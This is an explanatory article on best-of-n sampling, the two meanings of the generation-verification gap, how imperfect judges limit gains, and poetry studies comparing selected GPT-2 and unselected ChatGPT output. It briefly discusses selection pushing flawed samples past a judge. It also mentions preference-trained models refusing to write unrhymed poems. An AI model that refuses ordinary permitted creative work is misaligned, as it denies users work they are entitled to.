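# The generation-verification gap and whether selected AI samples predict typical output

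## What are best-of-n selection and the generation-verification gap?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model, an AI system that writes text, code or mathematics in reply to a prompt. A user gives the model the same prompt n times, a judge scores the replies, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The generation-verification gap measures how well the judging works, but researchers use the term for two different quantities. Better judging increases one and decreases the other.

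Best-of-n selection and the generation-verification gap both bear on the claim that later models will produce by default what people can select from a model's samples today. On this view, the best of a hundred stories from a current model shows what an ordinary story from its successor will be like. The claim is more plausible for some kinds of work than for others, and much of the difference depends on who or what can pick out the good samples, and how easily.

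### Samples, judges and coverage

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over possible replies. In practice, the model generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token changes the probabilities of everything after it, so a single different token near the start can lead to a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated requests give much the same text and there is nothing to select from.

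A sample is one reply drawn in this way. A model's typical output means the median quality of its unselected samples, the level that half of them fall below. For pass-or-fail tasks, the usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) give a clear early example of best-of-n in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on school arithmetic problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained another model on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions at a fairly high temperature and returned the one with the highest estimate. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) did slightly better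 than a model about 30 times larger, with 175 billion, that answered once at temperature zero.

A verifier, or judge, scores the samples. It may be a program that runs tests on code, a proof checker such as Lean, a reward model (a model trained on preference data to score outputs), the generating model itself, or a person. An oracle verifier is an idealised judge that always recognises the best or correct sample. Researchers can imitate one on a benchmark by using the answer key, but a user with a new problem doesn't have one.

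Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it from data by drawing a large number N of samples for a problem and counting the c correct ones. The chance that a random subset of k contains a correct sample is then

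1 − (number of ways to choose k from the N − c wrong samples) / (number of ways to choose k from all N),

and they average that figure over the problems.

Coverage has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the set.

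### Two quantities under one name

Song and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for what a verifier adds. They start from the average true quality of a model's samples, let the verifier discard or down-weight the samples it scores poorly, and measure the average again:

gap = average quality after the verifier's filtering − average quality of a single draw.

The definition allows any pairing of generator and verifier. When the model judges its own samples, the result is the self-selection gain. The paper's example is a babysitting problem with five sampled answers, three of them right, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. For any one prompt, the gap equals the covariance between the verifier's weights and true quality, divided by the average weight.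 The gap is therefore positive exactly when the verifier's weights tend to rise with quality on the samples that this particular model produces.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the babysitting case, the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%.

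Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same phrase for what the verifier misses:

gap = pass@K − success rate of the picked sample.

This is the selection shortfall. A large value means the model often produces a correct answer but the judge often fails to choose it.

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a single draw, several samples per problem bring coverage to 60%, and the model, judging its own work, picks a correct sample for 42% of problems. The self-selection gain is 42 − 30 = 12 points, and the selection shortfall is 60 − 42 = 18 points. The two always add up to coverage minus pass@1, here 30 points, which is the most that selection could add. In the table, the single-draw rate stays fixed while the judge or the number of samples changes.

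| Case | Single draw | Coverage | Picked sample correct | Gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 60% | 42% | 12 | 18 |
| Pick at random | 30% | 60% | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Oracle verifier | 30% | 60% | 60% | 30 | 0 |
| More samples, same judge | 30% | 80% | 50% | 20 | 30 |

With the samples fixed, a better judge increases the gain and reduces the shortfall by the same amount, so a "large gap" is good in Song and colleagues' sense and bad in Saad-Falcon and colleagues'. In the last row, more samples raise coverage by 20 points, but the judge turns only 8 of those points into correct picks, so both gaps grow.

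Something similar happens with real models. Brown and colleagues drew samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, and with reward models. Over that range, the largest improvement in accuracy from either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gain over Iyengar's single-draw figure of 27% rose from about 13.5 points to 14.4, while the shortfall from coverage grew from 42 points to 57. (This is the broader kind of gain, since the model was not grading its own answers.) A user who needed one answer would still have received a wrong one more often than not, even though, judging by coverage alone, the model had nearly mastered the benchmark.

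Other papers use the phrase more loosely, for any case where a model checks answers more accurately than it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complain that researchers write about "the" gap in very different settings. They distinguish factual gaps (recognising a name versus recalling it), computational gaps (checking a solution versus finding one) and aesthetic gaps (recognising good prose versus writing it).

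### Is checking easier than producing?

Best-of-n selection is useful mainly when judging a reply is easier than writing a good one. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as one reason for their method, calling verification "a simpler task than generation in general", and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes it as the recurring finding that best-of-n systems depend on.

The intuition draws heavily on computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. As of late November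 2026, there was no publicly known answer to whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, which would mean that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), distinguishes this formal conjecture from the looser idea that whatever one can efficiently verify one can also efficiently compute. Discussions of language models nearly always rely on the looser idea.

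John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people have drawn too much from the belief that P and NP differ. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief supports only the claim that checking is often easier than solving among those problems. It doesn't establish whether checking is easier for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

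In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei agrees that many tasks are much easier to verify than to do, but he also gives examples of tasks that aren't. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits people.

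Critics replied to Wentworth that a judge need not settle the hard cases. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an inscrutable one can ask instead for a plainer program, or for a proof that it halts. Similarly, a large number that is the product of exactly two primes is easy to make and, as far as anyone knows, hard to recognise, but it is easy to check if the maker supplies the primes. Wentworth responded that problems arise when something is pushing solutions past the judge, because flaws then collect where the judge does not look. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. The critics granted part of this but replied that a specific flaw is usually quick to confirm once someone has pointed it out. That seems right, though confirming that no flaws remain is harder.

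In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between his views and those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth understands Christiano to think that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would imply that people can safely delegate work in some deep and general sense.

For best-of-n, Wentworth's point about pressure matters more than the halting problem. Picking the highest-scoring sample out of thousands selects for whatever the judge overrates, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the search will find a bad one with an excellent score. The critics' remedy also applies to best-of-n. A judge can reject every sample it can't follow and wait for one it can, but this takes more draws and loses good samples that happen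 to be hard to follow.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. After further training on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to trivia questions, and that only the largest models gained on small Sudoku grids, a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. The trivia results probably conflict with Davidson and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues had models judge answers supplied from outside, some of them wrong, whereas a model that grades its own answers mostly sees errors it already rates as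 plausible.

The slogan is too general to settle any particular case. Selection needs scores that rise with quality on the samples at hand, and it can work even if checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Whether the scores rise with quality has to be measured for each task.

### When selection works

A judge can pick a good sample only if the model produces one. Brown and colleagues point out that any model which gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, so what matters is whether good samples turn up within a feasible number. If one sample in a thousand is good, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even 10,000 attempts per problem can be too few. With that many, none of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved a single problem in a set of competitive programming tasks.

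A judge also has to recognise the good samples, and keep doing so as the number of samples grows. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the judge selects it if it exists. In the worked example, that is 60% × 70% = 42%. Drawing more samples reliably raises only the first probability. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, performance improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score well. For this reason, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be accurate both on ordinary samples and on samples from a generator trained against it. It argues that, by this standard, sound verifiers that need few resources to run exist today only where formal rules determine the result, as in proof checking,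 running programs and games.

Judging also has to be practical at the scale the search requires. Best-of-n involves generating n samples and judging each one, and the judging can take more resources than the generating. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating a simple majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computation per query. Human judges are slower still. A reader who needs ten minutes for a short story would need almost 17 hours for a hundred of them, and might not rank the last by the same standard as the first. Wei observes that some of this work can be done in advance. Once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each further check takes almost no effort. This helps with competition problems and code, but not with short stories, which have no answer key.

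## Why have selected samples been read as a preview of later models?

Much of the historical evidence that selected samples preview later models comes from poetry, even though poems have no answer key. In 2019, a patient reader could find an occasional good poem among hundreds of bad ones from a language model. By 2024, ordinary readers in an experiment could not reliably tell a model's poems from a famous poet's, even though nobody had picked out the model's best ones.

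### How many poems does a curator have to read?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who made poems with several generations of language models, tracked their progress by a screening ratio, the number of samples a curator reads to find one worth showing. A program that chose letters at random would produce an astronomical number of pages before it matched one from Shakespeare, while a reasonably intelligent person can write a plausible page on the first try. In 2020, Branwen estimated that language models were between these extremes and improving quickly.

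| Model | Samples read per good one |
|---|---|
| Small neural network that writes letter by letter | thousands |
| GPT-2, smallest version (117 million parameters) | a few hundred |
| GPT-2, largest version (1.5 billion parameters) | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), with a well-tuned prompt | about 5, perhaps 3 |

If anything, the comparison favored GPT-2, which Branwen had given extra training on poetry. OpenAI did not yet allow this for GPT-3, so Branwen could only prompt it. Branwen still found many of GPT-3's first attempts acceptable, and thought its average poem was better than the work of almost any teenage poet.

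A screening ratio also gives some information about typical output. If a fraction q of samples meets the curator's standard, the curator reads 1/q samples on average to find one. A ratio of 100 means that 1% of samples meet the standard, and a ratio of 5 means that 20% do. The median sample meets it only when the ratio falls to 2. With GPT-3 the ratio fell most of the way to 2 in a single step, but Branwen would still have left out its typical poem.

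The ratio depends on the curator as well as the model. Suppose the quality of a model's poems follows a bell curve, and a later model's average is 1.5 standard deviations higher with the same spread. The next table shows the effect of this improvement for three curators, whose standards lie 1, 2.3 and 3.5 standard deviations above the earlier model's average. The middle row roughly matches Branwen's figures.

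| Curator | Earlier model | Later model | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1.5 | about 4-fold |
| Middling | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 20-fold |
| Strict | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 44 | over 90-fold |

The strict curator sees by far the largest gain in the ratio but still has to read dozens of poems to find a good one, while the lenient curator already finds the later model's typical poem good enough. Two people could therefore watch the same progress and disagree about whether selected quality had become typical. Real curators do differ. Three friends who edited a book of poems by code-davinci-002, a 2022 relative of GPT-3, estimated that about 90% of its output was boring, repetitive or plagiarised. That is a ratio of about 10, worse than Branwen's figure for an older model.

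Any fall in the ratio may also come partly from a curator learning to write better prompts. Branwen argued that GPT-3 often failed because of a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, so samples could prove that a model had an ability but not that it lacked one. At temperature zero, for instance, a model given a bad prompt can return the same dull poem every time.

Some selection never appears in the ratio. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022) quotes an eerie GPT-3 story and calls it a "rigged demo". In the story, characters in a Harry Potter pastiche seem to work out that they are living inside a text generator. Janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher, made it with Loom, a tool that lets the user choose among several continuations at each point in a story. Janus worked this way for a long time and chose a favourite, and the blog quoted the best parts. Choosing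 among four continuations at each of 20 points takes only 80 samples, but the result is one of about a trillion possible stories. A story picked this way can be much further from the model's typical output than the best of 80 complete stories would be.

### Selected and random poems from GPT-2

An experiment can isolate the effect of selection, which one curator's estimates cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) reports two experiments with a total of 830 participants. In the first, the researchers chose GPT-2 poems and matched them with poems by untrained writers. Judges trying to tell them apart were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance.

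The second experiment tested selection directly, using poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. The researchers gave the largest GPT-2 the first two lines of a published poem and had it write a batch of continuations. One group of judges saw the poem that the two researchers agreed was the best in the batch, while the other saw one drawn at random from the same batch. The model, the prompts and the human poems were the same for both groups, so selection was the only planned difference.

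Each judge read ten pairs of poems, each pair with one by a human and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for identifying them correctly. Separate judges read the pairs and chose the poem they liked more. Random guessing would give 5 out of 10 in every cell.

| GPT-2 poem | Pairs identified correctly | Pairs in which judges preferred the human poem |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the researchers | 5.37 of 10 | 6.23 of 10 |
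| Drawn at random | 6.55 of 10 | 6.69 of 10 |

Judges detected the random poems well above chance. Their score on the picked poems was not significantly above chance, but it came close (p = 0.07), so they may have had a slight ability to detect them. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is much stronger (p < 0.001).

Selection helped GPT-2's poems pass as human more than it helped judges like them. It removed about three quarters of the judges' advantage over guessing when they tried to identify the human poem, but only about a quarter of their preference for the human poem. Judges still chose the professionals' poems over even the best GPT-2 poems more often than the reverse.

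### Unselected poems from ChatGPT

Four years later, Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, repeated the test with no selection. They used ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model descended from GPT-3, and preregistered the prediction that readers would do no better than chance. They based this prediction on the preview argument. People had failed to detect the best GPT-2 poems, and Porter and Machery expected ChatGPT's ordinary poems to be at least as good. The prediction was about a model that already existed, but it could have failed.

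One study used five of the less popular short poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to write a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results, whatever their quality. Each of 1,634 participants read the ten poems for one poet and labelled each as human or AI. Participants were right in 46.6% of the 16,340 judgements.

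The readers scored below 50% because they noticed real differences between the poems and drew the wrong conclusion from them, calling the AI poems human more often than the human ones. If they had guessed, their accuracy over so many judgements would have been very close to 50%. Some may have taken rhyme as a sign of a human author, for example, when 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout and only 40% of the human poems did. Readers were slightly more likely to be wrong when they were more confident.

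In a second experiment, 696 new participants rated five of the human poems and five of the AI poems. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, they rated the AI poems about one point higher on average, and every AI poem scored higher than every human poem. Telling readers that a poem came from an AI lowered its rating by about 0.8 points, whoever had written it. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to follow, and then took their liking as evidence of a human author. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense and 29 times that an AI poem didn't.

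Together, the two studies look very much like a case of selected quality becoming typical. Judges failed to identify GPT-2's poems as AI-written only when a person had chosen the best one, but they failed to identify ChatGPT's first five poems without any such selection. Porter and Machery also cite an experiment by Hitsuwari and colleagues (2023), in which readers rated AI haiku made without human intervention as highly as human haiku, and rated AI haiku made with it higher. The same argument exists for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but a program can check those answers, whereas the result for poems depends on who is reading.

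The comparison between the two studies is also uncontrolled. GPT-2 continued two lines of a real poem, while ChatGPT followed an instruction that named a poet. Köbis and Mossink's judges compared poems in pairs and earned money for correct answers, whereas Porter and Machery's judges labelled poems one at a time for a flat fee. The human poems also differed, as did readers' ideas of what AI writing is like. No one ran the direct test of showing the same readers the best GPT-2 poems alongside ordinary ChatGPT poems written from the same prompts.

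This matters most for the change in preference. Readers leaned towards the human poems in the first study and towards the AI poems in the second. ChatGPT's typical poem may be better than GPT-2's best, or the second set of human poems may have been harder to enjoy. For instance, four of the five genuine Chaucer poems were in Middle English.

### Are the unselected poems any good?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and was appalled by the "staggering banality" of the AI poems. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in any of the fifty, except arguably in a simple tale about a greedy merchant who repents. He also found that ChatGPT had copied some of its best lines. One Chaucer imitation is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and an imitation of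 Emily Dickinson begins with a complete stanza she wrote.

Davis supports this judgement by counting verse forms. Excluding the copied Chaucer, 47 of the 49 AI poems alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consist of four-line stanzas. Nearly all use one of two rhyme schemes, AABB or ABAB. Apart from the Shakespeare imitations, which are at least sonnets, the poems hardly resemble the style of the poets they are supposed to imitate.

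These habits make the poems easy to recognise. Davis proposes a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones, and five of the six human poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's sonnets. The poems were therefore indistinguishable only to people who didn't know what to look for. Davis expects that readers would have scored very well after seeing five examples of each kind, though nobody tested this.

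About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery found that those with more experience with poetry did no better, but the sample included so few regular readers that this is weak evidence about critics or poets.

Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why people liked the AI poems and thinks that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem can be reasonable. The human poets in the experiment mostly hadn't written for a mass audience, and Davis suspects that Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost would have done better. The difference between popular and critical taste isn't new. Davis recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen unsigned poems, and some students praised bombast and sneered at John Donne.

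The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite lesson on Marginal Revolution (2024), the blog he co-writes. In a post that shares the paper's title, he argues that people's poor taste does little to reduce the importance of the result. That is fair if the question is what most people will read and enjoy, but it is less convincing as a reply to Davis, who complains that the poems are bad.

The preview argument did well on Porter and Machery's test. Selected GPT-2 poems had passed as human with lay readers, and so did a later model's unselected poems. Neither experiment showed that critics admired the selected poems, so the argument gave no reason to expect critics to admire the later model's. Davis's reading suggests that ChatGPT's poems hadn't earned such admiration, though Davis is only one reader. How far expert and lay judges differ over prose is a separate question.

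### What made the later models better?

The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the easiest part of this history to interpret, because nobody used selected poems to produce it. OpenAI built a model more than 100 times larger and pretrained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing from the internet. GPT-3 was not trained to imitate Branwen's favourite GPT-2 poems, and it had no special training in poetry. The training text accidentally included a little GPT-2 output, because people had discussed GPT-2 online. But much of what Astral Codex Ten describes is GPT-2 failing by repeating the same sentence. GPT-3 sometimes fell into such a loop and then wrote that the text was an example of a language model's output.

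A model's typical poem can improve a great deal even if no one has an easy and reliable way to pick out good poems. Someone had to pick out GPT-2's best poems, but that selection played no part in making the next model better. Those poems were informative because they showed that a next-word predictor could sometimes write good poetry, and more training on human writing made such poems less rare. On this account, the forecast depended on more pretraining continuing to improve models, which a good sample could not guarantee by itself.

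ChatGPT is a less clear case because its developers trained it on human preferences as well as human text. People judged its replies, and further training made the kinds they favoured more common. Some of the difference between GPT-2's poems and ChatGPT's may therefore come from training on human selections, and the two poetry experiments can't separate this from the effect of larger pretraining.

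Preference training also changed what a typical poem was like. Astral Codex Ten compared an older GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, and found the newer one efficient, to the point and boring. The older model gave varied answers when asked for a random number, while InstructGPT usually gave 63, even at the same temperature. Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the same narrowing in creative work, where outputs begin to sound alike and some models refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. This narrowing would explain much of what Davis counted.

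The GPT-3 samples Branwen chose to publish in 2020 included parodies, puns and a recreation of the poems by a mechanical bard in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. In Porter and Machery's experiment, ChatGPT mostly produced tidy rhymed quatrains. Someone who took Branwen's selection as a preview would have correctly expected the next models to write verse more dependably, but would have misjudged what most of that verse would be like.

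## How much quality can an imperfect judge recover from many samples?

The people who picked GPT-2's best poems read the candidates and judged them by their own taste. When a program, a model or a hired rater picks instead, the chosen sample may be well short of the best one drawn. The gap depends mainly on how closely the judge's scores follow true quality. Drawing more samples can partly make up for a poor judge, but it takes a great many, and beyond some point more samples may stop helping or even make the choice worse.

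### The gain from selection

Suppose that the quality of a model's samples for one prompt follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation σ, and that the judge's scores follow one too. Let ρ be the correlation between scores and quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose scores have nothing to do with quality. On average, the picked sample then exceeds a single draw by

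gain = ρ × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It equals 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The mean and median of a bell curve coincide, so the formula also gives the gain over typical output.

We can derive the average quality of the picked sample by measuring scores and quality in standard deviations from their averages. The quality of any sample is then ρ times its score, plus a remainder that is independent of the scores. The judge picks using only the scores, so the remainder averages zero in the picked sample, as in any other. The highest of n scores averages m(n), so the average quality of the pick is ρ × m(n). Multiplying by σ converts this back to the original units.

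*Proof-Carrying Cognition* proves the result and checks it in simulations with 20,000 trials per setting. The simulated gains were always within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula. With 4,096 samples, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain.

Halving the correlation halves the gain, and extra samples make up for little of the loss because m(n) grows so slowly. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises m(n) by about 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 choosing from 100 samples gains 1.25 standard deviations, while a perfect judge gains 1.27 from 6. Under a common approximation, an imperfect judge needs n^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect judge with n, which would be 1,296 in this example instead of about 100. The approximation becomes accurate only for very large searches, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition*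 found that it overstated the requirement 8-fold to 24-fold in small ones.

The spread σ matters as much as the judge. Training that makes a model's outputs more alike reduces how much any judge can gain by selecting among them. Preference training seems to have made ChatGPT's poems more alike in this way.

### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

Researchers more often report a judge's pairwise accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the better of two samples. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, an accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation of

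ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)),

with the angle in radians. To see why, take two independent samples and consider the difference in their quality and the difference in their scores. These differences also have correlation ρ, and the judge is right when they have the same sign. Two normal variables with correlation ρ and mean zero have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Setting that equal to a and solving for ρ gives the formula.

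The table applies both formulas. Gains are in standard deviations of the model's samples. The last column shows how many samples a perfect judge would need to match the imperfect judge's gain from 100.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Perfect judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.31 | fewer than 2 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | nearly 3 |
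| 67% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 | about 20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 100 |

Judges of open-ended work such as fiction and research proposals can realistically reach accuracies from the mid-50s to the high 70s in percentage terms, and the quality of their picks varies widely within that range. With 100 samples to choose from, the average pick of a judge with 54% accuracy is as good as a sample at the 62nd percentile of unselected output, compared with the 97th percentile for a judge with 77% accuracy. A judge with 60% accuracy would need more than a million samples to match a perfect judge choosing from ten. A weak judge's pick from a large batch is therefore close to typical output and is poor evidence of the best the model can do.

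These figures assume independent samples from one model for one prompt, and an accuracy measured on random pairs of such samples. Benchmark builders often depart from this, for example by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality or by pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The judge with a correlation of 0.5 is right about 67% of random pairs, but would be right about 85% of the time on pairs whose quality differs by at least two standard deviations, which make up about 16% of random pairs. Someone who put 85% into the formula would expect a best-of-100 gain of about 2.2 standard deviations, when the actual gain is 1.25. Mistaken labels lead to an underestimate instead, because correct judgments that disagree with them count as errors.

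Only the order of the judge's scores affects the pick, so stretching or squeezing the scale makes no difference. Pairwise accuracy also depends only on order, so it is a better guide than ordinary linear correlation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested this on 21 programming problems, with a language model as judge. A prediction based on rank correlation had a median error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 79 for one based on linear correlation. But a formula that treats errors as random noise can be too optimistic. In an artificial programming domain, a judge that looked only at surface features had a correlation of about 0.5 but delivered only about a third of a perfect judge's result.

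### The ceiling for right-or-wrong answers

Many tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, and many judges simply accept or reject. Let p be the chance that one sample is right, t the share of right samples that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate), and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts (the false-positive rate). A random sample is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Among accepted samples, the share that are right is therefore

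tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

This expression does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes the judge more likely to accept something, but it does not make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. With p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 32%. With the same judge and p = 0.3, it is 79%.

Iyengar calculates the success rate for any n by multiplying this ceiling by the chance that the judge accepts at least one sample. In the harder example, the judge accepts 14% of samples, so success reaches 25% after 10 samples and is almost at the ceiling after 30. Coverage keeps rising and passes 99% at 100 samples, when the selection shortfall is 67 points.

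The same calculation is simpler in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, less than 1% of the answers this judge accepts are right. To raise that to half, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in a thousand wrong answers. A model's rarest successes, which might be the most interesting preview of its successors, therefore require the most reliable judge.

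Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the loss through Youden's index, t − f, where t is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and f is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Sampling until the judge accepts an answer closes a fraction p(t − f)/(tp + f(1 − p)) of the gap between the single-draw success rate, p, and 100%. In the harder example, that fraction is 29%, which raises success from 5% to 32%.

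Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured such ceilings for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The benchmarks' original tests served as the judge, while much larger test suites determined which solutions were really correct. For example, one task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

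Weaker models' solutions that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong than stronger models' passing solutions. For some of the weaker models, passing solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, so no amount of sampling would have let them match it. Tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The models are old, but the argument applies to any judge that accepts some wrong answers.

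In the HumanEval solutions that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar found that wrong solutions passed the original tests 1.5% of the time when they came from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% of the time when they came from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous result, though it may look like the opposite, because how often wrong solutions pass is different from how often passing solutions are wrong. A strong model makes far fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its passing solutions can be wrong even though each mistake is harder to catch. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, for example, about 12% of Vicuna's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar's figures also show that a judge's false-positive rate can vary widely between models, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

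A wrong answer may also do more harm than a right answer does good. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct submission as 1, a wrong one as −4 and no submission as 0. With these scores, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when the compute used for sampling was ignored. A model that can solve a task usually does so within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a solution that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. With smaller penalties the best limit was much higher for some models, and with large enough penalties it was zero.

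Consulting more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majorities accepted fewer wrong answers, and using nine judgements raised the success rate with 64 samples by 4.8 points.

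How strict the judge should be depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a coding agent solved 32.5% of problems in one attempt. Filtering those attempts through a language-model judge reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no others to submit. A strict judge became worth using at about four attempts. Iyengar proposes making such choices by running a small pilot on tasks with known answers. Across several benchmarks, the best version of this method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

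### Why small searches don't reveal the ceiling

Most judges give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse this case with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold loosens. They prove that best-of-n accuracy on a given question depends only on p and the shape of this curve.

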